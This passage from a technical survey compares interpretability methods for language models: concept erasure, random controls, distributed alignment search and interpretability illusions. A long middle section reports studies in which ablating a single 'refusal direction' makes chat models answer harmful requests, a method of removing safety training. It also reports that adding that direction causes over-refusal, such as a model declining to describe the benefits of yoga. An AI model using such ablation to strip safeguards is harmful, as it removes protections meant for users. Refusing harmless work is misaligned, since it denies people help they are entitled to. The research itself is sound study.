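The second row of the table is a matched-rank random control. Any edit may do some damage, so researchers repeat the edit on random subspaces with the same number of dimensions and attribute only the excess damage to the concept. Ablating k random directions out of d removes an average share k/d of an activation's squared length. That share is 47 percent for the 360 dimensions that INLP removed from BERT and about 2 percent for the 17 that LEACE removed. The random control in that experiment had rank 18, so it was a fair match for LEACE but far too weak for INLP. It therefore doesn't show how much of INLP's damage at layer 6 would have occurred after removing any 360 dimensions.

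Controlling for the number of directions removed can overturn a finding about a concept. Ravfogel and colleagues reported that 35 rounds of INLP raised the correlation between GloVe's word similarities and human judgements from 0.373 to 0.489. Mean projection, which hides gender from linear probes about as well, left the correlation at 0.373. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* then added random projections after mean projection and obtained the same improvement as INLP, which shows that the gain came from removing many directions, regardless of which ones.

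The random control does not show that SAL overstates the effect of erasure. SAL has the same rank as *LEACE*, so both are compared with the same random control, and both appear to have a large effect that random removal lacks. But SAL ignores correlations between directions, so it changes more of the activation than necessary. It also has no offset, so it moves activations towards zero instead of towards their average, which removes a part that all word classes share.

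*LEACE* probably causes some excess damage too. For three of the four Pythia models, including the two in the table, the loss after erasure is higher than the token-frequency predictor's. This is probably because the later layers receive activations unlike any that occurred in training. Lost information cannot explain it, because a model with no information about the context could still use token frequencies.

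Random directions are also a weak comparison because most overlap only slightly with anything the network uses, whereas a concept's directions often have high variance and coincide with those of other properties. A fairer control would match both the rank and the size of the change to the activations, or would erase an unrelated property with the same number of values. Jin and colleagues also cite Rozanova and colleagues, who found that amnesic results become hard to interpret when the removed subspace is small compared with the whole space or when random controls vary widely. Rozanova and colleagues added the opposite test, which keeps the concept's directions and discards the rest.

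### Does the subspace contain the concept?

The two tests can give different answers. In the example with two copies of grammatical number, either coordinate is enough to read the concept, so removing only one leaves it readable from the other. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* gives each test its own measure. Erasure is the share of the model's information about a concept that is lost when the subspace is removed, and encapsulation is the share that the subspace provides on its own. Two further measures, containment and stability, concern how pure the subspace is and how much removing it interferes with other information.

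Guerner and colleagues measure the information using the language model's own next-word probabilities, such as those of "walks" and "walk" after "The kids", instead of training a probe. Correlations between number and other features can distort this measurement. Suppose a text contains "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Knowing which verb is coming then reveals its number, so even after a perfect removal of the number direction, the rest of the activation would seem to contain all 0.88 bits of information about number. To break the correlation, they combine the subspace part of one activation with the remaining part of another, chosen at random. They then measure how much of the information comes from each part.

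They found the subspaces with *LEACE*, at rank one for each of these concepts.

| Concept | Model | Erasure | Encapsulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number, English | GPT-2 large | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Verb number, English | Llama 2 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Grammatical gender, French | French GPT-2 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Ambiance, restaurant reviews | GPT-2 large | 0.84 | 0.09 |

For verb number, removing one direction erases about three quarters of the information, and that direction alone provides about half. Removing it does almost no harm to other information about the next word, with a stability of 1.00 in GPT-2 large and 1.05 in Llama 2. For ambiance, removing the direction erases most of the information, but the direction alone provides almost none. A researcher who ran only the erasure test would rank ambiance as the best isolated of the three concepts.

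These figures fall short of the complete erasure that *LEACE* guarantees against linear probes. Guerner and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was a nonlinear encoding or correlated properties in the data that misdirected *LEACE*. The way a model computes probabilities may also contribute. The probability of a plural verb is a sum of exponentials over many words, not a linear function of the activation, so it can still carry information about the concept when the class means are equal.

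The experiments fixed k at the number of values minus one, so it is unknown whether a second direction would supply the missing half. That many dimensions can equalise the means but may not capture the whole concept. If encapsulation rose steadily at k = 2 and 3 while containment stayed high, verb number would need more than one dimension. If encapsulation stayed near 0.5, the missing information would more likely depend on the subspace and the rest of the activation together.

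The single direction was still enough to control the verb. When Guerner and colleagues replaced an activation's component along this direction with one from a singular or plural context, both English models preferred the verb form that matched the new context almost as reliably as they had chosen the correct form before the intervention. The same intervention failed for French gender, where encapsulation was only 0.34.

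## Ablating a behaviour: refusal in chat models

Removing one direction is always enough to hide a two-valued label from linear probes, but no theorem guarantees that it will change the model's behaviour, so any such change is an empirical finding. Refusal is the best-studied case. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and the refusals are easy to recognise because they use stock phrases such as "I'm sorry".

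### One direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed many candidate vectors, each the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They kept the vector that controlled refusal best on validation prompts while disturbing other behaviour least.

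The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction ablated, they refused far fewer and often gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

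*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) examined wording that makes models refuse more often. In eight models, moving activations back along a single direction fitted to each model reversed between 41 and 92 percent of the increase. Random directions of the same length changed the refusal rate by at most two percentage points. The rest of the increase could come from other directions, or the edit may have been too small.

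Both studies used k = 1, so they can't show whether a second direction would add anything. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* tried k = 1, 2, 3 and 5 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. It treats a behaviour as t-dimensional if control improves up to t directions and then levels off, under both addition and ablation. By this standard, refusal of harmful requests is one-dimensional in both models. But the direction isn't unique, because several methods found different directions that worked about equally well.

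Arditi and colleagues also found that removing the direction can be much less effective when a model has a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). On another set of 159 harmful requests, Llama-2 7B with the direction removed complied with 80 percent when it had no system prompt, but with only 23 percent when it had its default one, which includes safety guidelines. For Qwen 7B, the figures were 75 percent without a system prompt and 79 percent with one. Their further tests suggest that the content of the guidelines doesn't fully explain the difference. Whether one direction looks sufficient can therefore depend on why the model is refusing.

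### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenged the single-direction view more directly. They looked for perpendicular unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_k$ that form the edges of a cone in which every direction controls refusal. They allowed only non-negative weights on these vectors, because reversing a refusal direction would weaken refusal.

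Their optimisation had three goals: adding a direction should make the model refuse harmless requests, ablating it should make the model answer harmful ones, and ablating it should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. They scored both the edges of the cone, $b_1$ to $b_k$, and random directions between them.

They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and ablating them one at a time. The weakest sampled direction had less effect as the cone's dimension grew, and the decline was steeper in smaller models. The largest acceptable dimension depends on how weak an effect one is willing to count, so five is not a sharp limit.

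Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that larger models support larger cones because their activations have more dimensions (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one). If so, the cone's dimension partly measures the width of the network. They also found that ablating several directions together sometimes has more effect than ablating one, depending on how the directions were found.

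### Could a single score produce a cone?

They conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. To see how far a cone supports this conclusion, suppose a network has only one refusal mechanism. Its later layers compute one linear score, s = w · h, where w is a unit vector, and the model refuses whenever s exceeds 1/2.

Adding αr to an activation changes the score by α(w · r), so any r with a positive component along w causes refusal if α is large enough. Such vectors fill half the activation space, and that half contains cones of every dimension up to d. In a k-dimensional cone centred on w, each edge has a component of 1/√k along w. At k = 5, adding an edge changes the score only 45 percent as much as adding w. If directions were tested only by addition, a single mechanism would therefore give a cone whose weakest directions have less effect as k grows.

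Ablation is more demanding. Removing r changes the score to

$$s - (w \cdot r)(r \cdot h),$$

so the later layers have to read r, and the activation has to contain it. Suppose harmful prompts have the activation h = w, so their score is 1. Ablating a direction with component c along w leaves a score of 1 − c², and the model stops refusing only if c² is at least 1/2. The squared components of perpendicular edges add up to at most 1. Two edges could therefore both pass only if each sat exactly at the limit, and three could never pass. With a slightly lower refusal threshold, even two would fail.

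Real activations contain components shared by all inputs as well as the score, and these components can help a direction pass the ablation test. This weakens the argument for several mechanisms. Suppose the activation is (1, 0, 2) for harmful prompts and (0, 0, 2) for harmless ones, where the first number is the score and the other two have no effect on the output. A cone has perpendicular edges (0.5, 0.71, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.71, 0.5). Ablating either edge lowers the harmful prompts' score from 1 to 0.25, mostly because of the constant 2, and ablating a direction between the edges lowers it further. Ablation never makes the model refuse a harmless prompt, and adding any direction in the cone with α = 1.5 always does. This two-dimensional cone therefore meets all three goals in a network with a single refusal score.

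Researchers could expose the problem by using an offset, which means subtracting the average harmless activation before computing the component to remove. Ablating either edge would then lower the score only to 0.75, and the model would still refuse. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) gives another reason to use an offset. Ablation without one doesn't guarantee that the resulting activation is meaningful, and in one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, it produced nonsense. Wollschläger and colleagues ablated without an offset, so repeating their search with one would show how much of each cone depends on components that harmless prompts share.

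Their better evidence for separate mechanisms comes from a second search, in which they looked for directions that could be ablated with little effect on how strongly the others were present in the activations. This is a stricter condition than being perpendicular. They found several such directions, though each new one had less effect on refusal. They acknowledge that they trained all the directions towards the same target responses, which may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

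### Different reasons for refusing

A chat model may also decline because a request is incomplete, because it can't do what the user asks, or because the user has treated it as a person. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a difference-of-means direction for each of eleven refusal categories in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table covers six of these categories in Gemma-2-9B. The second column compares each category's direction with one for general safety refusals. The next two show how many harmless requests the model refused when the researchers added the category's direction at moderate and high strength. The last shows how many refusals in the category remained when they ablated a single safety direction.

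| Category | Cosine with general safety direction | Harmless requests refused, moderate steering (%) | Harmless requests refused, strong steering (%) | Refusals left after ablation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.70 | 65 | 100 | 0 |
| Help with crimes | 0.73 | 66 | 100 | 0 |
| Unqualified advice | 0.51 | 82 | 100 | 6 |
| Unsupported requests | 0.30 | 38 | 96 | 45 |
| Treating the model as a person | 0.23 | 38 | 97 | 45 |
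| Incomplete requests | 0.13 | 38 | 88 | 34 |

Sampling noise doesn't explain the low cosines. When Joad and colleagues recomputed a category's direction from different prompts, the average cosine between the versions was at least 0.95.

They describe steering as a single control knob because every direction produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Part of this similarity is a ceiling effect, since strong steering makes Gemma refuse almost everything. But the moderate results also fit this description, although some directions needed stronger steering than others to have the same effect. For example, the direction for treating the model as a person needed twice the strength of the crime direction before Gemma refused 66 percent of harmless requests and nearly all harmful ones.

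Steering controls whether the model refuses, but the reasons it gives still vary with the direction used. When steered along the direction for treating it as a person, Gemma always cited its own limitations. When steered along the general safety direction, it always cited harm or ethics. The difference was weaker in Llama-3-8B. A researcher who scored the reasons Gemma gave, instead of whether it refused, would not find steering one-dimensional.

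Ablation gave yet another result. Removing the safety direction eliminated nearly all of Gemma's safety refusals but left a third to almost half of the refusals in the last three categories. A network with two numbers per activation can reproduce this disagreement. In this network, harmful requests have the activation (1, 0), impossible requests (0, 1) and ordinary requests (0, 0). One version refuses if the sum of the two numbers exceeds 0.4, and another refuses if either number exceeds 0.4.

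| Edit | Refuses if the sum exceeds 0.4 | Refuses if either number exceeds 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Add (1, 0) or (0, 1) to an ordinary request | Refuses | Refuses |
| Ablate (1, 0) | Refuses only impossible requests | Refuses only impossible requests |
| Ablate (1, 1)/√2 | Refuses nothing | Refuses both kinds |
| Ablate both dimensions | Refuses nothing | Refuses nothing |

Both versions look one-dimensional under steering, because either direction is enough to cause refusal. Ablating one category's direction makes them look multi-dimensional, because the other direction can still cause refusal. In the first version, however, a single direction, (1, 1)/√2, controls every refusal. A difference of means would find it if the data mixed both kinds of request equally.

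Joad and colleagues fitted single directions to refusals from all the categories. Averaged over five samples of prompts, ablating one removed 96 percent of Gemma's safety and content-policy refusals but only 35 percent of its refusals of incomplete, unsupported and similar requests. The figures were 73 and 52 percent in Llama-3-8B, and 57 and 40 percent in Qwen-7B. Gemma therefore looks more like the second version of the network, in which ablating the shared direction leaves some refusals in place.

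These results can't show how many directions would be enough, because every ablation in the study removed a single direction, and a poor direction can fail for reasons other than being only one. Two of the directions for Gemma came from the same safety dataset, each computed from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. Ablating one removed 96 percent of the safety and content-policy refusals, but ablating the other removed 2.5 percent, so a researcher who had only the second would have concluded that no single direction matters.

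The same doubt applies to refusals that a model produces on instruction. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* told models to refuse every request, even harmless ones, and found that even five dimensions didn't give reliable control. Ablation had little effect in Llama at any k, while in Qwen it reduced refusals but also made the text incoherent. The paper infers that this kind of refusal has a much richer geometry. However, it fitted these subspaces to activations at the end of completed responses, so they may describe text that already contains a refusal instead of whatever led to it. If so, adding more dimensions of this kind wouldn't improve control.

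Over-refusal is when a model declines a safe request because it resembles a harmful one. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) distinguishes causal linearity, where ablating one direction changes the behaviour, from representational linearity, where one direction summarises the activations well. It reports that refusal of harmful requests has both properties in Llama-3.1-8B and that over-refusal has neither.

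Maskey and colleagues' evidence is weaker for over-refusal. Ablating the general refusal direction substantially reduced over-refusals, from 55 to 25 percent, but it reduced correct refusals more, from 65 to 20 percent. A task-aware method eliminated over-refusals and left correct refusals at 30 percent. These results show that ablating the general direction does not selectively remove over-refusals, but they don't show that over-refusal needs a higher rank. The study also needed more principal components to cover 80 percent of the variance in over-refusal activations. Those activations came from different tasks, and the study found that task was the main source of structure in the middle layers, so the extra components may describe translation and sentiment analysis instead of refusal. All 48 over-refusals in the main dataset came from those two tasks.

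### Rank as a record of training

Models often begin their refusals with the same few words, and this may be one reason why a single direction works so well. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, tested the idea in OLMo-2, a model with one billion parameters. When training teaches a model to begin a response with token r, the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's activation is

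$$g = \sum_j p_j w_j - w_r,$$

where $w_j$ is the output vector for token j and $p_j$ is the probability the model gives it. If every refusal in the training data starts with "I", every gradient contains the same term, $-w_r$, and the updates tend to push activations in a common direction. Varied openings spread the updates over several directions.

Labunets measured the spread with the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Each row of the matrix is the activation for one harmful prompt minus the average harmless activation. The stable rank is 1 if all the rows lie along one direction and k if k directions contribute equally. Unlike the ordinary rank, it barely changes when the matrix gains many tiny components. In OLMo-2 it was typically between 1 and 3.

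In the most controlled experiment, Labunets fine-tuned the model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different opening tokens, and compared the first checkpoint of each version that refused at least 60 percent of the questions. More varied openings led to a higher stable rank, and ablating the difference of means then removed fewer refusals. The measured dimension of refusal therefore depends partly on how the training data worded the refusals, so two models could refuse the same questions about equally often and still differ in rank.

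The experiment covered one small model and did not test whether ablating several directions would restore the effect. Stable rank also can't be the whole explanation. Across the released OLMo-2 checkpoints, stable rank was similar after supervised fine-tuning and after the later stages of training, and the refusal directions were closely aligned. Yet ablating the direction removed far fewer refusals at the supervised fine-tuning checkpoint than at the later ones.

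## Swapping a subspace between inputs

Ablating a direction removes part of the activation, and later layers may react to the removal itself instead of to the missing concept. An interchange intervention instead replaces that part with the same part of the activation from another input. If that input has a plural subject and the model switches from "was" to "were", the swapped part contains something the model can use to select the verb form. Researchers often find such a part by training its directions with gradient descent, but they usually still have to choose the number of directions.

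### Distributed alignment search

Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in 2023. Suppose a researcher wants to find where a model stores the number of a subject. The base input is "The senator", which calls for "was", and the source input is "The senators", which calls for "were". DAS then works as follows:

1. Choose a layer, a token position and a rank k.
2. Take k random unit vectors that are perpendicular to one another, and make them the columns of a matrix P.
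3. Run the model on both inputs and record the activations $h_b$ and $h_s$.
4. Replace the base activation with $h_b + PP^\top(h_s - h_b)$ and let the remaining layers finish the base run.
5. Adjust P to make "were" more probable, keeping its columns perpendicular and the model's own weights fixed.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with other pairs until the output follows the source, then test P on new pairs.

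The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the model gives the answer that would be correct for the swapped-in value.

Researchers who run DAS on the benchmarks RAVEL and MIB set k before training, as they would a learning rate, and training never changes it. RAVEL tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, while leaving its other attributes alone. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) notes that both benchmarks include whole-state patching (k = d) as a baseline, which is expected to fail on RAVEL's pairs because it changes every attribute at once. A lower score at high k can therefore mean that the subspace includes other attributes.

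Boundless DAS, a later version, learns k as well. It trains a rotation of the whole activation space, which gives d directions in a fixed order, and a boundary along that order. It swaps only the values along the directions inside the boundary. Gradient descent can't train a hard boundary, so each direction starts with a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on its distance from the boundary, and training gradually sharpens these weights towards 0 or 1. A penalty on the boundary's width keeps the subspace small. The learned k therefore depends on the strength of that penalty, which researchers still have to choose, and this choice is harder to see than a direct choice of k.

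### Does DAS limit the rank of a causal effect?

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho and colleagues followed their probe sweep with a DAS sweep in five models, again using correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA questions. The table gives the AUROC at most of the ranks they tried.

| Model | k = 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.751 | 0.742 | 0.741 | 0.762 | 0.748 | 0.750 | 0.735 |
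| GPT-2 Large | 0.784 | 0.783 | 0.763 | 0.779 | 0.739 | 0.754 | 0.750 |
| Llama-3B | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.944 | 0.941 | 0.938 | 0.943 | 0.935 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.924 | 0.925 | 0.927 | 0.919 | 0.914 | 0.917 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.909 | 0.905 | 0.916 | 0.915 | 0.912 | 0.903 | 0.894 |

The scores peak between one and five dimensions. Cho and colleagues argue that this result provides evidence about rank that steering and erasure can't, because either can succeed with a single direction whatever the mechanism. DAS varies the subspace dimension k explicitly, so they conclude that at most five dimensions carry the causal effect.

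They are right about steering and erasure, but DAS is open to the same objection.

 

Suppose a linear classifier gives an activation the score w · h. Swapping the single direction w/‖w‖ changes the base's score to

$$w\cdot h_b + w\cdot(h_s - h_b) = w\cdot h_s,$$

which is exactly the source's score. One direction is therefore always enough to transfer a linear classifier's verdict, however many dimensions the model uses. This matters because Cho and colleagues ran DAS on saved activations and trained the swap to flip a classifier's prediction. No later layer of the language model ran, so the sweep can't show how many dimensions those layers use. If the classifier was linear, like the paper's main probes, any advantage of three or five dimensions over one has to come from training or from noise. The advantage is small in any case: k = 1 is within 0.011 of the best score in every model.

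Even if the swaps had changed the model's own output, success at rank k would show only that k dimensions are enough to produce an effect on the inputs tested. Steering with one vector shows the same for k = 1, so DAS isn't the only method that can give an upper limit on the number of dimensions needed. Evidence that a mechanism needs several dimensions would have to come from lower ranks failing despite good training, and rank one didn't fail in these five models.

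An upper limit for one effect also does not apply to every use of a concept. In the earlier example of a network that stores grammatical number twice, once for verbs and once for pronouns, swapping the verb copy would change every verb. A sweep that scored only verbs would peak at k = 1 and miss the pronoun copy.

### A dormant pathway

A swap can also succeed by using a route that the network normally leaves idle. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a small linear network to show how. It turns an input number x into three hidden numbers and then into one output y:

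$$h = x\,(1, 0, 1), \qquad y = (0, 2, 1)\cdot h = x.$$

The first hidden number varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. The third carries x from input to output.

With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, swapping the third number gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected number with the dormant one, changes the hidden numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This swap looks just as successful, although the third number is still 1. The output changed because the two inputs differ in the disconnected number, and swapping along this direction turns that difference into a change in the dormant number, from 0 to 2.

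To look for this in a real model, they gave GPT-2 Small sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just as John is about to hand something over, so that the right next word is "Mary". They trained single directions to carry the order of the two names, so that a swap between sentences with opposite orders would make the model answer "John". One direction was in the hidden activation of layer 8's MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, and another was in the layer's full output. The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured as the difference between the two names' logits. At 100 percent the preference is gone, and above that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

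| Part swapped | Preference removed (%) | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole layer output | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Learned direction in the layer output | 140.7 | 74.8 |

A matrix turns the MLP's 3,072 hidden numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction is an illusion, while further tests support the direction in the layer output. They add that higher-rank subspaces can produce the same illusion, so raising k does not rule it out.

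Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They see these effects as facts about how networks represent information, and expect activations to vary naturally along directions that later weights ignore. They also object that the MLP direction flipped at most 4.2 percent of answers, whereas their own DAS work on the language model Alpaca reached about 85 percent. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that shifts the preference by half is important even if it rarely flips the answer alone.

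The reply's most specific argument is about the test for an illusion, which removes the disconnected part of a direction, the part that the output weights cannot read, and checks whether the effect survives. Wu and colleagues applied the test to (0, 0, 1), which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, and found that this direction looks like an illusion too. Removing the disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap using this shortened vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

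That result depends on leaving the vector shorter than length one. Rescaling it to length one, as the original code does, removes the problem, though Wu and colleagues expected it to make the problem worse. Swapping along (0, 2, 1)/√5 gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of exactly 5. But the illusory direction also passes the rescaled test, because its readable part points the same way as (0, 2, 1). With a single output number, every readable part lies along one line, so the test can't tell the two directions apart in this network. The test is more informative in GPT-2's MLP, which has 768 outputs.

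Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels "illusory" and "faithful" are artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden activations lets the illusory direction take over the faithful one's role. This makes it hard to settle whether "illusory" is the right word. The MLP result is easier to interpret. Swapping all of the MLP's activations doesn't move the answer towards the wrong name, but swapping one learned direction does.

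### Why a part can exceed the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz worked out when this happens. Let z be the logit of the source's answer minus the logit of the base's answer, and let Δ = $h_s - h_b$. Let w be the gradient of z, which gives the change in z per unit of change in each activation coordinate, taken halfway between the two activations. To first order, which means ignoring curvature, adding a vector v to the activation changes z by w · v. A rank-k swap adds $PP^\top\Delta$, so its effect is

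$$w^\top PP^\top \Delta = \operatorname{tr}(P^\top \Delta w^\top P).$$

The two sides are equal because a single number is its own trace, and the factors inside a trace can rotate without changing it. Averaging over pairs gives

$$\text{mean effect} = \operatorname{tr}(P^\top M P), \qquad M = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[w\Delta^\top + \Delta w^\top\big].$$

M is the symmetric version of the average $w\Delta^\top$, which leaves the trace unchanged. When k = d, $PP^\top$ is the identity matrix and the mean effect is tr M, the effect of whole-state patching. Now let the columns of Q span everything perpendicular to P. Since $PP^\top + QQ^\top$ is also the identity,

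$$\operatorname{tr}(P^\top M P) + \operatorname{tr}(Q^\top M Q) = \operatorname{tr} M.$$

The effects of swapping perpendicular parts of a subspace add up to the effect of swapping the whole subspace. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has a negative effect.

Their two-dimensional example has Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). The concept changes only the first coordinate, but the output responds to both. Then

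$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues (1 ± √2)/2, or 1.207 and −0.207. The largest effect that one direction can have is the larger eigenvalue, and its eigenvector lies halfway between Δ and w.

| Part swapped | Change in the activation | Effect on z |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction (0.924, 0.383) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
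| Direction (−0.383, 0.924) | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The direction with the largest effect isolates the concept less well than (1, 0) does. It moves the second coordinate by 0.354, although switching inputs never changes that coordinate. This adds more to the effect than the smaller change in the first coordinate reduces it. The last direction in the table has a negative effect only because it moves the second coordinate the opposite way.

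If w is (0, 1) instead, whole-state patching has no effect, but swapping along (1, 1)/√2 has an effect of 0.5. This is the simplest example of a dormant pathway. In the three-number network of Makelov and colleagues, the same formula gives a maximum effect 2.08 times that of whole-state patching. Swapping along the direction that produces this maximum, from x = 5 into x = 1, would give an output of about 9.3, which matches neither input.

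For a given angle θ between w and Δ, swapping one direction can have at most ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of swapping the whole activation. At 45 degrees, this factor is 1.207. Across tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees at the readout, the last layer's activation at the final token. At that angle, swapping one direction could have up to 3.3 times the effect of swapping the whole activation.

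### The shape of a rank sweep

At rank k, the largest possible mean effect is the sum of the k largest eigenvalues of M. The table gives this sum for two cases with three-dimensional activations. In the first, Δ = (1, 0, 0) and w = (1, 1, 0) for every pair. In the second, half the pairs have Δ = w = (1, 0, 0) and the other half have Δ = w = (0, 1, 0), as might happen if the two halves contrast different answers.

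| k | Same gradient for every pair | Two unrelated kinds of pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.207 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.207 | 1 |
| 3 (whole activation) | 1 | 1 |

In the first case, the effect stays level and then falls as k grows, so a larger k doesn't always produce a larger effect. The level stretch shows that the output measure depends on one direction, as a comparison between two fixed answers usually does. It doesn't prove that the concept has one dimension, because the same pattern appears even if Δ points in many different directions across pairs, as long as w keeps the same direction and isn't aligned with the average change.

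Measurements at the readout match both patterns. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS at ranks up to 64 in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. On each model's typical two-answer task, the rank-64 effect was 0.97 to 1.00 times the rank-one effect, excluding Gemma-2, which caps its logits. On the name task, which had twenty possible names, DAS reached only 0.15 to 0.23 times the whole-state effect at rank one, but 1.13 to 1.60 times at rank 16. The rank needed here depends partly on how many answers the researcher included, much as the rank of language in the three-language network depended on how many languages were tested.

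These results also weaken the common assumption that the best k in a sweep is the one with the largest effect. If the effect is larger at k = 1 than at k = d, the extra dimensions may contain noise or unrelated concepts, but they may also be correcting an effect that was too large at k = 1.

### Changing only the objective

How far DAS overshoots depends on the training objective. The usual objective, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the source's answer becomes more probable, even after the swap has matched the effect of changing the whole input. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared it with a squared error that is smallest when the swap matches that effect exactly, keeping the model, pairs, rank and random starting directions the same.

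This comparison was run at the readout because the reference value there is exact. Only the final normalisation and the output matrix come after it, so whole-state patching reproduces the source's output completely. Over 1,168 combinations of model and task, rank-one DAS trained with cross-entropy had a median effect 2.34 times the whole-state effect, an excess of 134 percent. Training with squared error instead removed nearly all of this excess, and the median distance from the whole-state effect was 3.0 percent.

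As expected, training towards a target gets close to it. Because the same activations allow both results, the size of a learned effect is weak evidence about what the network does by itself.

Learned directions still had a larger effect than whole-state patching when Tanyel and Ayvaz built pairs that change only the noun's number. In several of the agreement tasks, the original pairs also change the noun itself, and such differences between the source and the base may push the answer back. A learned direction would then have a larger effect than the whole activation because it isolates the concept, which would make whole-state patching the wrong reference. On the new pairs, the excess remained in all 84 combinations of model and task, with medians of 1.20 to 2.14 times the whole-state effect, compared with 1.17 to 2.09 on the original pairs.

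Choosing a target is harder inside the network, because one position in one layer normally carries only part of the effect. In six small models, rank-one DAS with cross-entropy exceeded whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. A squared-error loss aimed at the effect of changing the whole input still overshot by a median of 9 percent of that effect, compared with 11 percent for cross-entropy. Aiming the squared-error loss at the site's own whole-state effect removed most of the excess. The difference of means, which uses no target, also came close to the whole-state effect on most tasks.

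The gap was large in Qwen2.5-0.5B for a film review that says "I cherished it", paired with a source that replaces the positive words with negative ones. Swapping the whole activation at the verb in layer 10 produced 9 percent of the effect of changing the input, while swapping the learned direction produced 86 percent. Holding the later attention patterns fixed reduced the learned direction's effect to 9 percent as well. Most of its effect came from making later tokens attend more to the verb, which changing the input hardly does at that layer. The first-order formula doesn't capture such changes in attention well, and DAS exceeded the formula's predicted maximum at 4,894 sites.

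Accuracy scores can hide this overshoot. Once whole-state patching gets every test pair right, a direction with three times its effect gets the same score. At the readout, the median accuracy of DAS per model was 0.96 to 1.00 with cross-entropy and 0.86 to 0.94 with squared error. A benchmark that ranks methods by accuracy would therefore tend to rank cross-entropy higher, even though it overshoots.

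Matching the whole-state effect doesn't prove that a direction is the right one, either. In the network of Makelov and colleagues, patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 has exactly the same effect as patching the whole activation, and so does patching along (0, 0, 1). Whole-state patching measures the size of the effect at a site, but identifying the direction responsible takes other evidence, such as which earlier components write to it and which later ones read from it.

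## Steering with one direction or several

In the simplest kind of steering, the number of directions makes no difference, although several studies report that subspaces steer better than single directions.

### Several fixed directions make one

Suppose a researcher adds k directions, each with its own fixed strength:

$$h' = h + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_k v_k = h + v.$$

Adding fixed amounts of several directions to a model's activations is the same as adding their sum, a single vector v that is the same for every input. For example, adding 3 units of (1, 0, 0) and 4 units of (0, 1, 0) is the same as adding 5 units of (0.6, 0.8, 0). The later layers receive identical activations, so we can't tell from the outputs how many directions went into the sum.

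A larger k gives the researcher more vectors to choose from. If a sweep with fixed strengths improves from k = 1 to k = 5, as a sweep over refusal directions might, the improvement comes from a better single vector inside the larger span. Adding several vectors is equivalent to adding their sum only when they are added at the same layer. If two vectors are added at different layers, the layers in between transform the first before the second is added.

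Rank matters when the change differs between inputs or between runs.

| Edit | Change to the activation | Does k matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Add k directions at fixed strengths | $\alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_k v_k$ | No, one vector does the same |
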